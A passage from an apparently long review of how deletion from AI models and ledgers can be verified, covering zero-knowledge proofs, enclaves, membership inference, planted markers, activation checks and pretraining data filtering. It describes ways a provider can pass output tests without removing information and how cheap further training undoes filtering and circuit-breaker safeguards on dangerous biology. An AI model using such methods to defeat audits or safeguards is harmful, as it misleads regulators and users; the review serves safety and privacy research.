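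The drawback is that every later proof still refers to the original dataset, so the system as designed would apparently require the provider to keep the patient's diagnosis on file to go on proving that the model doesn't use it. The system also protects against a provider that uses other records to imitate the effect of a deleted one.

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining. A company has sent a model to people's phones, where each copy has adapted to its owner's private data, and the company wants some of its original training data removed from every copy. This reverses the usual roles, because the phone has to prove the deletion and the company checks it. The company works out which weights matter most for the unwanted data and publishes a list of them. The phone sets those weights to zero and adjusts the others to do as little harm as possible to the model's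 performance for its owner. The right adjustment is the solution to a set of linear equations, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so the proof only needs to show that the listed weights are zero and that the equations hold.

They tested this by trying to remove 2.6 per cent of the training data from ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights. Accuracy on the unwanted data fell from 89.5 to 50.2 per cent, compared with 50.1 for a retrained model. Accuracy on the owner's data was 80.9 per cent, almost the same as before. But the method assumes that the phone has already committed to its real model. If the phone's owner commits to a different one, the method has the problem that Eisenhofer and colleagues found with proving only the deletion.

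For language models, most of the progress has been in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews VeriLoRA, a system that proves single steps of low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the large model fixed and trains a small addition to it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties each proof to a committed dataset and an agreed policy on what the dataset may contain. The check fails if the provider swaps in a record that the policy excludes or skips an update.

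Training all of a network's weights is harder to prove. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves single training steps of an image network. They consider this approach impractical for large language models and prove a finished model's test results instead.

| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Three passes over 100 records | Network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 min |
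| Wang and colleagues | One training step on 50 records | Network with 4 hidden neurons | 0.94 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 min |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | Language models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 min |
| Maheri and colleagues | One complete deletion | Image classifier with 86 million weights | About 2 h |

These times come from different hardware, and most cover a single step. In the system by Wang and colleagues, proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so proving a million steps for a network with roughly 40 weights would take about 11 days. SISA would reduce the work, because the provider would have to prove only the retraining of the shard that held the record.

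The figures for fine-tuning are more encouraging. At two to four minutes a step, a run of 1,000 steps would take one to three days to prove on a single processor, which would be practical for many companies. If the patient's page was only in the fine-tuning data, the provider could retrain the small addition without it and prove that it had done so. If the page was in the training data of the large model underneath, retraining the addition would not help, because the proof does not cover how that model was trained.

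Proving the full training of a large language model is still far from feasible. Xia and colleagues report that proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. If the same ratio held for full training, proving the training of Llama 2 70B, which took 1.7 million processor hours, would take 1.7 billion. They explain that AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers and have to account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on one chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

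Maheri and colleagues report that their proof is more than ten million times faster than a proof of retraining. They measured the time for their own proof but estimated the time for the retraining proof, about 25 million hours, by scaling up from small parts of the calculation. Even so, the company must check a proof of about 400 megabytes for every phone and every round of deletions, and each check takes ten minutes.

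### Trusted hardware

Special hardware can provide evidence of a calculation with much less overhead. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. When a program starts there, the hardware measures it, usually by computing a hash, and signs that measurement with a key certified by the manufacturer, a process called attestation. A verifier who recognises the hash knows which program is running and can trust its output without a mathematical proof.

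Weng and colleagues built a proof of deletion by running SISA in an Intel enclave. The enclave keeps a compact index of the data it may use. When a deletion request arrives, it removes the record from the index, cancels all saved weights that depended on the record, retrains them, and signs a statement linking the remaining data to the new model. A second enclave can monitor predictions and check that they come from the new model. This addresses the case where a provider deletes the data from one model but serves customers another. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave that case to separate proofs about the model's outputs.

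Weng and colleagues trained a test model with roughly 77,000 weights on a shard of 56,073 shopping records. The model is small by current standards but more than a thousand times the size of the network that Eisenhofer and colleagues used, for which proving the training took 24 minutes. Memory was the main obstacle, because a common version of the enclave left only about 94 megabytes for programs.

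*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still finds full-scale training inside such processors often impractical. It proposes running the heavy computation on an ordinary graphics chip while the enclave recomputes random samples of it, which can catch cheating but is not certain to. Nvidia's recent chips remove much of the difficulty by extending the protection to the graphics chip itself. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes how several of these chips can do large-scale training together inside one protected machine. With this hardware, the retraining itself would be the most demanding part of a proven deletion.

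In return, the verifier has to trust more parties. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the verifier checks signed statements from both the Intel processor and the Nvidia chip, so the patient has to trust both companies to protect their keys and design their chips well. She may also have to trust a cloud company, because *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the commercial services as essentially joint products of hardware makers and cloud operators. That is awkward if the same cloud company runs the model. Weng and colleagues also assume that the programs in the enclave have no bugs, and they don't consider attacks that steal the enclave's secret keys by observing side effects of its computation. A national regulator might accept these assumptions for a hospital's model, but a government checking a foreign provider's claim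 to have deleted dangerous knowledge might not.

### A perfect proof of a weak method

The protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues works with any deletion program that the parties agree on. They compare this to choosing a cipher for a secure internet connection, where a bad choice undermines everything else. For language models, a bad choice is easy to make. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven deletion methods on language models that had learned facts about invented authors. Gradient ascent, which is essentially the optimisation method with the 53-second proof, failed their test of forgetting and damaged the model's other knowledge. Two other methods also failed the forgetting test. A provider could prove that it ran any of these three methods and still leave much of the information in the model.

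Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that raises forgetting scores to those of a retrained model but keeps the original model in service. The original model drafts an answer, and the software rejects the draft if the altered model gives it a much lower probability than the original does. A valid proof that a provider followed this procedure would confirm that the old weights were still in use.

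Maheri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that forgetting "is not a cryptographic guarantee". They regard the proof as a foundation for tests of forgetting. Separating the proof from the tests is reasonable because researchers can study publicly, on their own models, whether a method works, but without a proof only the provider knows whether it ran the method for this patient. The argument is strongest for exact retraining, where there is little doubt that the method works. An approximate method that worked on the researchers' models may still fail on the provider's.

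Even with exact retraining, the proof covers only the record, not the fact in it. In the protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues, a record consists of the data and an identifier for the user who supplied it. If the same diagnosis appears under another user's identifier, or on a page that words it differently, it has a different hash and can stay on the training list. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds that a model may reveal confidential information after exact unlearning if the information follows from other data. The proof may therefore satisfy a patient who objects that their record was used without consent, but not one who fears that their diagnosis will be exposed.

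The safety team has a harder problem, because all these protocols start from something the parties can identify, such as a record, a field or a set of samples. The team could list 10,000 papers on dangerous pathogens, retrain the model without them and publish a perfect proof that it did so, but the model might still infer the papers' methods from textbooks.

The team could agree on a rule instead of a list, for example that a classifier must score every document and exclude those above some threshold. In principle, a proof like the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* could show a regulator that the provider trained only on documents that passed. The regulator would still have to find out how much the classifier missed and what the model could reconstruct from the remaining documents. Maheri and colleagues list removing concepts, rather than samples, among the problems their method leaves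 open.

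## The case for testing the finished model

A regulator who can't work out from the training data what a model might reconstruct can test the model itself. On this view, the model people use matters more than the procedure that produced it. If nobody can get a patient's diagnosis out of the model, her exposure is about the same whether the provider retrained the model, adjusted its weights or never stored the page in them. Testing also suits a safety team, which can write questions about dangerous pathogens and see how well the model answers them. It is less useful to a patient whose complaint is about consent.

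### Asking for the deleted information

The simplest test is to prompt the model for what it should no longer contain. A tester can enter the first lines of the patient's page and see whether the model continues with the rest, or ask what illness she had.

A clean result covers only the kind of prompt the tester tried. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large collection and none brings out the diagnosis. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, up to about three in every thousand prompts in that collection could still do so. The result sets no limit for other kinds of prompt, such as questions in another language.

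If the tester can see the model's probabilities, the test may find a trace of the diagnosis even when the model doesn't output it. The standard measure is the loss on a text,

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(word t, given the words before it)

where T is the number of words (strictly, of the word fragments that the model processes). A low loss means that the model predicts the text well. That alone proves little, since a model can predict a page of routine medical phrases without ever having seen it, so the tester needs something to compare the loss with.

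One option is to compare the model with its version from before the deletion. Tiwary and colleagues measure how much less likely each text has become. The drop should be large for the data requested for deletion and close to zero for other people's data. They summarise the result as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen requested item shows a larger drop than a randomly chosen retained one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Eight of the eleven deletion methods they compared changed the model in this recognisable way, but four of those eight also made it behave so oddly on the deleted data that an outsider could tell what the provider had removed. No method passed all four of their measures, which also covered forgetting and performance on the retained data.

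Only someone who has both versions of the model can make this comparison. It can help identify a provider who did nothing, but it shows only that the model's predictions about the page changed. A model can predict a page badly while still retaining some of its content.

### Estimating whether a record was in the training set

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether someone who can only query a model can determine if a given record was in its training data. This is often possible because models tend to behave differently on examples they were trained on, for instance by having lower loss on them. One of their datasets consisted of hospital discharge records, where membership is itself sensitive. After a patient's record is successfully deleted from a model, the test should no longer be able to distinguish it from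 a record the model was not trained on.

A strong version of the test trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without it, and asks which group the model under test resembles more:

P(loss, if trained with the record) / P(loss, if trained without it)

Versions of the test that need less computation apply one rule to every record. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) warns that these weaker tests may have led researchers to overestimate how much privacy unlearning provides. According to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), nearly all evaluations use randomly chosen records, which understates what remains because models memorise some records much more than others. An average can hide the records that are badly protected, and the record of a patient with a rare disease may well be one of them.

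Even strong membership inference attacks have limited power against large language models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports an AUC below 0.7 at every model size tested, for models trained with one pass over a typical amount of data. A test this weak will often find nothing whether or not the provider deleted the page.

A patient who wants to accuse the provider also has to show that the test rarely leads to false accusations. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that she can't show this for a commercial model. She would need to know how the same model would behave if it had not been trained on her page, and the only way to find out is to retrain it without the page. Many researchers have instead tested models on text written after their training, but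 newer text also differs from older text in other ways, such as the events it mentions.

The same problem can make a properly retrained model fail the test. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The retrained models had not seen those 200 texts in fine-tuning, so a sound membership test should give an AUC near 0.5. With abstracts of scientific papers, it gave 0.47 for both models. With excerpts from books, it gave 0.12 for one model and 0.26 for the other, far enough from 0.5 to fail a provider that had retrained as promised. The comparison excerpts came from a different group of books than the deleted ones. The researchers then retested only the model that had scored 0.26, using unused excerpts from the same group as the deleted ones, and its AUC rose to 0.52.

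A score near 0.5 can also come from damaging the model. One approximate method raises the loss on the deleted texts while training on the retained ones. At four of the seven strengths that Gulati and Wunder tried on the scientific abstracts, its average score fell within the range they count as chance, but the model's perplexity on the retained texts (its uncertainty about the next word) was at least 12 times as high as before. They therefore require a model to pass three checks, on membership, on whether the change is concentrated in the deleted data, and on general performance. Exact retraining passed in all three runs on the abstracts with the model they used for this comparison. None of the settings they tried for three approximate methods passed.

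This makes retraining necessary as a control, which seems to defeat the purpose, since a provider that can afford to retrain can use the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder answer that a few retraining runs can validate the test, which can then be used to evaluate cheaper methods on many deletion requests. That is reasonable for fine-tuning, but repeating the original training of a large model even once may cost too much.

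Membership inference can also test a claimed guarantee. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, repeatedly add a random half of some candidate batches to the training data, run the deletion method on them, and guess from the resulting model which batches were added. If the method achieves a given ε, the guesses can be right only so often, so a higher success rate refutes the claim. The audit showed that ε was often above 50 or 60 for methods without a formal guarantee, and even a guarantee with an ε of 5 means little. For certified methods, the lower bounds on ε were very small, which is consistent with their claims but doesn't confirm them, because a better guesser might find a higher one. The audit also examines the method over many training runs, not the one model that the patient is worried about.

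### Markers planted in the data

A user who expects to ask for deletion can prepare a way to check it. In *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), each participating user secretly picks four pixels, sets them to a fixed value in some of her images, and gives those images a false label of her choice, say "ship". A model trained on them learns to answer "ship" for any image with those four pixels set that way. After requesting deletion, she sends the model new images with the same pixels set and counts how often it still answers "ship".

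Let q be the chance of this answer if the provider deleted her data, and p the chance if it did not. She can estimate p by testing her marker before she makes the request, and q by testing a marker that she never planted. With n test images, the number of "ship" answers follows a binomial distribution, and she accuses the provider if it exceeds a threshold t. Two kinds of error are possible:

α = P(more than t successes, when each has chance q)

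β = P(at most t successes, when each has chance p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from 0 to t

Here α is the risk of accusing an honest provider and β is the risk of missing a dishonest one. For CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, Sommer and colleagues measured p = 95.67 per cent and q = 7.75 per cent. With 30 test images and α capped at one in 1,000, the threshold is 8. An honest provider's model would exceed it about three times in 10,000, while a model that still used the data would almost never stay below it.

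| Dataset | p (data kept) | q (data deleted) | β at average rates | Missed violations, single user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (pictures) | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10^−24 | 3.8% |
| ImageNet (pictures) | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10^−34 | 0.04% |
| AG News (news texts) | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10^−12 | 8.1% |

The tiny values of β assume that every user's marker works at the average rate. The rates vary, partly because one user's marker can resemble another's, so the last column is a better guide to what one person can expect. Three users who pooled their results would miss a violation on CIFAR10 less than once in 100,000 times. Even a single user would do far better than with ordinary membership inference, which missed 95 per cent of violations in the same setting. Three published techniques for removing such markers lowered p on CIFAR10 to between 59 and 76 per cent, but β at average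 rates stayed below one in 1,000.

These results come from users who marked half of their samples. Sommer and colleagues say a user needs at least a few tens of samples, and they assume the provider can't tell who is sending the test images. Users must also mark their data before it is collected, which the patient whose page a web crawler collected years ago had no chance to do.

Publishers of text can do something similar without false labels. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the site computes the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives, and ranks them. If the model never saw the article, the real number is no more likely to rank near the top than any other, so

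false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possible identifiers and k the lowest rank that the site accepts as proof. With a billion possible numbers and a cut-off of 1,000, the rate is at most one in a million, and nobody has to retrain anything. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) uses the same logic with random changes to a whole collection of documents. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner publishes one watermarked rewording of a text, keeps others private, and checks whether the model finds the public one more likely.

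All three were designed to prove that a model used a text. Their error rates limit the risk of falsely accusing the provider, but not the risk of false reassurance. If the model never memorised the real number, that number will rank somewhere in the middle, as it would after a deletion. Sommer and colleagues avoid this problem by first checking that the marker works.

Even if a marker worked and then disappeared, that may be weak evidence that the rest of the data was deleted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that approximate methods can remove marked samples much faster than genuine ones, so the marker may disappear while the patient's real records still influence the model. This matters less with exact retraining, because the provider removes the marked and genuine samples from the dataset together. Their alternative hides a user-specific seed in the genuine samples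 without changing the labels, but the provider has to cooperate by training the model in a special way from the start.

Membership inference and markers are of little help with hazardous knowledge because they test for traces of particular records. Output tests and tests that train the model further are still the natural choice for the safety team.

### Comparing activations before and after

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider who controls a model's outputs can pass output-based tests without removing the information from the model. Honest providers can also be mistaken. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) warns that unlearning methods may look effective from outside while the model retains the forgotten data internally.

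Zhou and colleagues therefore look at activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output. Their method, Representation Unlearning Verification, runs the original and the new model on the images that the user wants deleted and compares the activations in four ways:

- whether different units respond most strongly to an image
- how far the activations as a whole have changed direction
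- whether an image still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference images
- whether an image has become less similar to reference images with the same label

Any update to a model shifts its activations somewhat, so the verifier makes the same comparisons on an equal number of retained images and looks at the difference between the two groups. It then shuffles the images between the groups many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. It accepts the deletion only if at least two of the four measures differ clearly from the shuffled results. In one experiment, leaving out the retained images cut accuracy from 99.1 to 84.2 per cent for requests to delete a whole class, and from 95.7 to 77.4 per cent for requests to delete individual samples.

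In the main tests, the verifier accepted genuine deletions an average of 98.9 per cent of the time for class requests, such as removing every picture of one person, and 94.9 per cent of the time for sample requests. The tests covered two exact and four approximate deletion methods, using ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and FaceScrub, a collection of face images.

The verifier also has to reject updates that delete nothing. When the researchers trained a model further on the images it was supposed to forget, the verifier wrongly accepted 3.2 per cent of class requests and 7.1 per cent of sample requests. Partial deletions are harder to catch. When the provider had removed only three quarters of the requested data, the verifier accepted 84 per cent of class requests and 65 per cent of sample requests.

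The sample figures apply to the patient's request but are probably too optimistic. The sample requests in the main tests covered a tenth of the data, while hers covers one page. If training left little trace of that page in the weights, even an honest retraining might change them too little for the verifier to accept it. Zhou and colleagues have not yet extended the method to models that generate text.

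The method also needs the original model, the new model and the data to be deleted, so the provider has to keep all three until the check is over. It assumes that the software running the models reports their real activations. Attested hardware might ensure this, but Zhou and colleagues leave that problem outside their method. Without such assurance, the verifier has to trust the activations instead of the outputs, and both come from a machine the provider may control.

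### Fixing the weights before choosing the test

A cryptographic proof can reduce this dependence on the provider's honesty. zkLLMPoT, a system by Liang and colleagues, proves the score that a particular set of weights achieves on a test while keeping the weights secret.

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss on a text, and the range of scores that it will accept.
2. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, after which it can't swap them for others.
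3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the provider.
4. The provider runs the committed model on the texts and returns the score with a zero-knowledge proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof and whether the score lies in the accepted range.

The second step must come before the third because a provider that knew the questions in advance could adjust the weights to do well on exactly those questions, and a valid proof would then certify a misleading score. If the weights are fixed first, the provider can prepare only for questions it guesses. An auditor who reuses last year's questions loses this protection.

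A proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 chip for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. The provider also makes a commitment once for each set of weights, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. Liang and colleagues measured the network's main operations on synthetic inputs, for a text of 512 word fragments, and added up the results for each model. The figures are therefore estimates for those operations, not timings of a complete audit. If every text needed its own proof, a test with 1,000 texts would take about 14 hours at 50 seconds each, which is still practical for a regulator.

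zkLLMPoT is this fast because it proves a single pass through the model instead of every step of its training. The proof therefore establishes a test result but not the model's training history. A model trained on the patient's page and one trained without it can produce the same score, and the proof is valid for both.

Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use the system to check membership by requesting the loss on a single text and treating a very low value as a sign of memorisation. The patient's auditor would then know the true loss on her page, but would still have to estimate the loss of a model trained without the page. Gulati and Wunder needed retrained models to estimate that, and the proof doesn't make it easier.

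The order of steps is more valuable to the safety team, because a government could keep its questions about pathogens secret until the provider had committed to the weights, and could then be sure that the score belonged to that model. The government would still learn only how the model did on those questions. It would also need separate evidence that customers receive answers from the committed weights, which other systems, including zkLLM and zkGPT, can provide for individual answers.

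## The case for keeping the data out of the ledger or the model

Editing a block, proving that a model was retrained and testing a finished model all happen after the information has gone in, and some designers would rather keep it out. The hospitals can hold the patient's record in an ordinary database and write only a short reference to it on the ledger. A company that trains a language model can remove text about dangerous pathogens before training starts, or have the model look facts up instead of storing them in its weights. The verifier's work then shifts from checking deletion towards checking what went into the ledger or the model.

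### Off-chain storage

With off-chain storage, the hospital saves the patient's record in its own database, computes a hash of it and writes the hash into block 1. A doctor elsewhere who receives the record can hash it again and compare the result with the hash in the ledger. If the two match, nobody has altered the record since the hospital wrote the block. When the patient asks for erasure, the hospital deletes the record from its database as it would any other record. The hash stays in block 1, so every later link remains valid and nobody needs a trapdoor.

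Designers often keep data out of the ledger for reasons unrelated to privacy. Stach and colleagues point out that a ledger takes more computation to manage as it grows and has limited ability to process data.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

The hash that stays on the ledger lets anyone test guesses about the record, as do the hashes on Eisenhofer and colleagues' list of deleted records. In 2012 Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained on the FTC's technology blog why this is easy for Social Security numbers. They have nine digits, so there are only a billion candidates, and a laptop can hash them all in a few minutes. Someone who hashes them in advance and keeps an index can then find the number behind any hash instantly. In a later post, FTC staff extended the warning to phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses.

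Putting more into the record doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the hospital hashes the patient's identity number together with one of 10,000 diagnosis codes. A stranger would have to try up to 10^13 combinations, which takes just under three hours on a machine that computes a billion hashes a second. The patient's employer, who already has her identity number, would have to try at most 10,000.

### Salts, keys and commitments

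The usual remedy is to add a long random number s, called a salt, before hashing:

h = H(record, s)

If s has 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and the same machine would need some 10^22 years to try them all. This protects the patient only while s stays secret. Password systems normally store the salt in readable form beside the hash. A public salt makes the precomputed index useless, but an attacker can still test a billion identity numbers against one patient's hash. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky made this objection in the comments under Felten's post, and Felten agreed that "salt" was the wrong word, because he meant a secret that the holder protects. To erase the record, the hospital has to destroy both it and the salt.

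The hospital can also encrypt the record, put the encrypted version on the ledger and destroy the key when the patient asks for erasure. The advantage is that the ledger preserves the record for as long as someone keeps the key. But the whole encrypted record stays on the ledger after the key is destroyed, so anyone who copied the key earlier, or who breaks the cipher decades later, can read all of it.

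A commitment avoids the second danger. Some commitment schemes are perfectly hiding: the published value fits every possible record equally well, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal which one the hospital committed to. The simplest chameleon hash has this property too. But when it is used as a commitment, nobody should hold the trapdoor, because its holder could later present a different record as the original.

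| On the ledger | What the hospital destroys | What could still expose the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | The record | Guessing, by anyone |
| Hash with a secret salt | The record and the salt | A surviving copy of the salt, which makes guessing possible again |
| Encrypted record | The key | A surviving copy of the key, or a broken cipher |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | The record and its random number | A surviving copy of the random number |

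In every row except the top one, erasure depends on destroying a small secret, and the patient can't confirm that no copy survives. If one does, the ledger can make her position worse. She could dismiss an ordinary leaked document as a forgery, but if the salt leaks too, anyone can hash the two together and check the result against the ledger to confirm that the document is genuine.

### The European guidelines

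The European Data Protection Board covers all these techniques in its Guidelines 02/2025. It adopted a consultation draft on 8 April 2025, according to PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026). The final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), dates from 7 July 2026. It differs from the draft in very few places, mostly to clarify terms, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*.

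The EDPB says an organisation can't excuse a failure to erase data by claiming that the technology makes erasure impossible. If the designers didn't plan for deletion, the organisation may have to delete the whole blockchain. The EDPB also treats encrypted records and salted hashes as personal data, and regards a hash without a salt or key as generally inadequate for a public chain. It advises against recording personal data on a ledger in plain, encrypted or hashed form, because requests for erasure then become hard to grant. If an organisation must put something on the ledger, the EDPB prefers a value that mainly proves a record existed, such as a pointer, a commitment or a keyed hash. It doesn't fully explain how accepting keyed hashes fits with its advice against hashes. The most natural reading is that keyed hashes are a fallback for organisations that can show they need a ledger at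 all.

Under the guidelines, the hospital can comply without physical deletion if it makes what remains on the ledger anonymous. The entry itself must not identify the patient, and the hospital must erase any off-chain data that could identify her indirectly. The definition of anonymous is still under discussion, since the board opened a consultation on separate anonymisation guidelines on the same day.

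Off-chain storage also leaves the identifiers of the people who make transactions on the ledger. On most ledgers these are public keys that every participant can see, and they count as personal data if someone can connect them with a person. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* describes a way to avoid this in a log of who has looked at employees' data. Each time a manager opens an employee's file, the manager and the employee each create a new key pair and use a hash of the public key as a pseudonym for that one entry. Outsiders can't link two entries to the same person, but either party can prove that an entry is theirs by signing a message with the matching private key. Erasure then means deleting the link between the pseudonym and the person. The entry also holds two encrypted copies of the details, one for each party, and both parties keep evidence of the exchange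 on their own computers. If the manager asks for erasure, the employee's copy of that evidence may still identify the manager.

During the consultation, some respondents complained that the guidelines "ban public blockchains". In its report on the responses, EDPB (2026) describes this as a general opinion unrelated to the guidelines' substance. The board still prefers permissioned ledgers, where an authority decides who may take part, because they make responsibility easier to assign. The complaint has some basis, since the board recommends public chains only where the purpose requires public access, and tells organisations that don't need a ledger's strong integrity to look at other tools.

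### What the ledger no longer guarantees

The hospitals chose a ledger so that no single party could alter or withhold the records. Off-chain storage gives up part of this. Stach and colleagues list the weaknesses of a central database that a distributed ledger is supposed to fix: everyone depends on its availability, and its operator controls the data. The hash still exposes a change to an off-chain record. But if the hospital loses its database or goes bankrupt, the other participants have only the hash of a record that nobody can recover. If the hospital refuses to produce an embarrassing record and says that the patient asked for erasure, the hash can't show whether she did. The participants also can no longer audit everything that happens to the data, because it is processed outside the ledger.

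An auditor can check that block 1 contains no readable diagnosis and that the hospital used a salt. To verify the deletion, the auditor has to inspect the database, its backups and the place where the hospital kept the salt. This is a standard data protection audit. It is easier than auditing a deletion on an ordinary ledger, mainly because fewer parties hold the record.

### Removing dangerous text before training

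The closest equivalent for a model is to filter its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a language model trained without text on dangerous biology would lack that knowledge and be hard to teach it later. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions whose answers are close to the topic of biological weapons but not themselves dangerous.

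Their filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for 6,178 terms that a language model had drawn from scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, go straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, then identifies which of the rest concern the subject. Applying both stages throughout added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

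The researchers' "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards everything the word list catches. It removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36 per cent of a smaller, better-quality set used at the end of training. Their "weak" filter treats the main set the same way but applies the classifier to the smaller set, where it removed 4.96 per cent.

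A model can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio set, where random guessing scores 25. Three other language models picked the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer choices alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions when measuring the effect. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and can't compare them.

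| Model | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they rated answers separately, but stayed roughly ten points above chance on multiple choice. That gap could come from clues left in the questions or from remaining knowledge, and the scores can't distinguish the two. Filtering reduced general knowledge slightly. The baseline score was only 43 per cent, though, so the model was fairly weak and had a modest amount of knowledge to remove.

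### Further training and supplied text

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 24,453 papers about the subject. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such further training. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best such safeguards in the comparison. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

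The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more for little extra money. They expect good training text to be the scarce resource, and note that the makers of WMDP spent over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) similarly estimates that the computing needed to reverse the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, provided that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and the skill to use it.

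A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put each abstract in the prompt with its question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking made models much worse at this task, so the two methods complement each other. But every combination failed against an attacker who trained the model further and also supplied the text. The researchers suggest that this matters less than it seems, since a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could read it themselves. I would be cautious about applying that argument to much more capable models, which can do more with a paper than most readers can.

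They also tried replacing the dangerous text with false versions, hoping that a misinformed model would be harder to correct. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary from the false documents.

### Protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested how durable filtering is in protein language models. These models train on proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learn to fill in missing letters. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them openly, and some have left viral data out of training as a safeguard.

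The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on a standard protein collection. They then trained more models on versions of the collection that left out viral proteins. The smallest exclusion removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11 per cent of the entries), and the largest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 per cent).

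Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The effect grew with size, because larger models gain more from viral data. Between the smallest and largest sizes, models trained on unfiltered data improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. Retroviruses accounted for most of the loss, and at the largest size they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation prediction had become worse.

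They then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins until those models matched the unfiltered ones. The costs below are for one large group of viral proteins, at the study's rate of $4 an hour for an H100 chip.

| Model size | Computing cost of full recovery |
|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million weights | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

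The recovered models became slightly worse on other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so this attacker doesn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues rely on. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering needs support from controls on the models or on the data. They see some hope for controls on data because a model's skill with a viral family depended mainly on having seen that family. But a filtered model's predictions for viral proteins also improved a little when they trained it on experimental results for non-viral proteins only, which the filter would have allowed.

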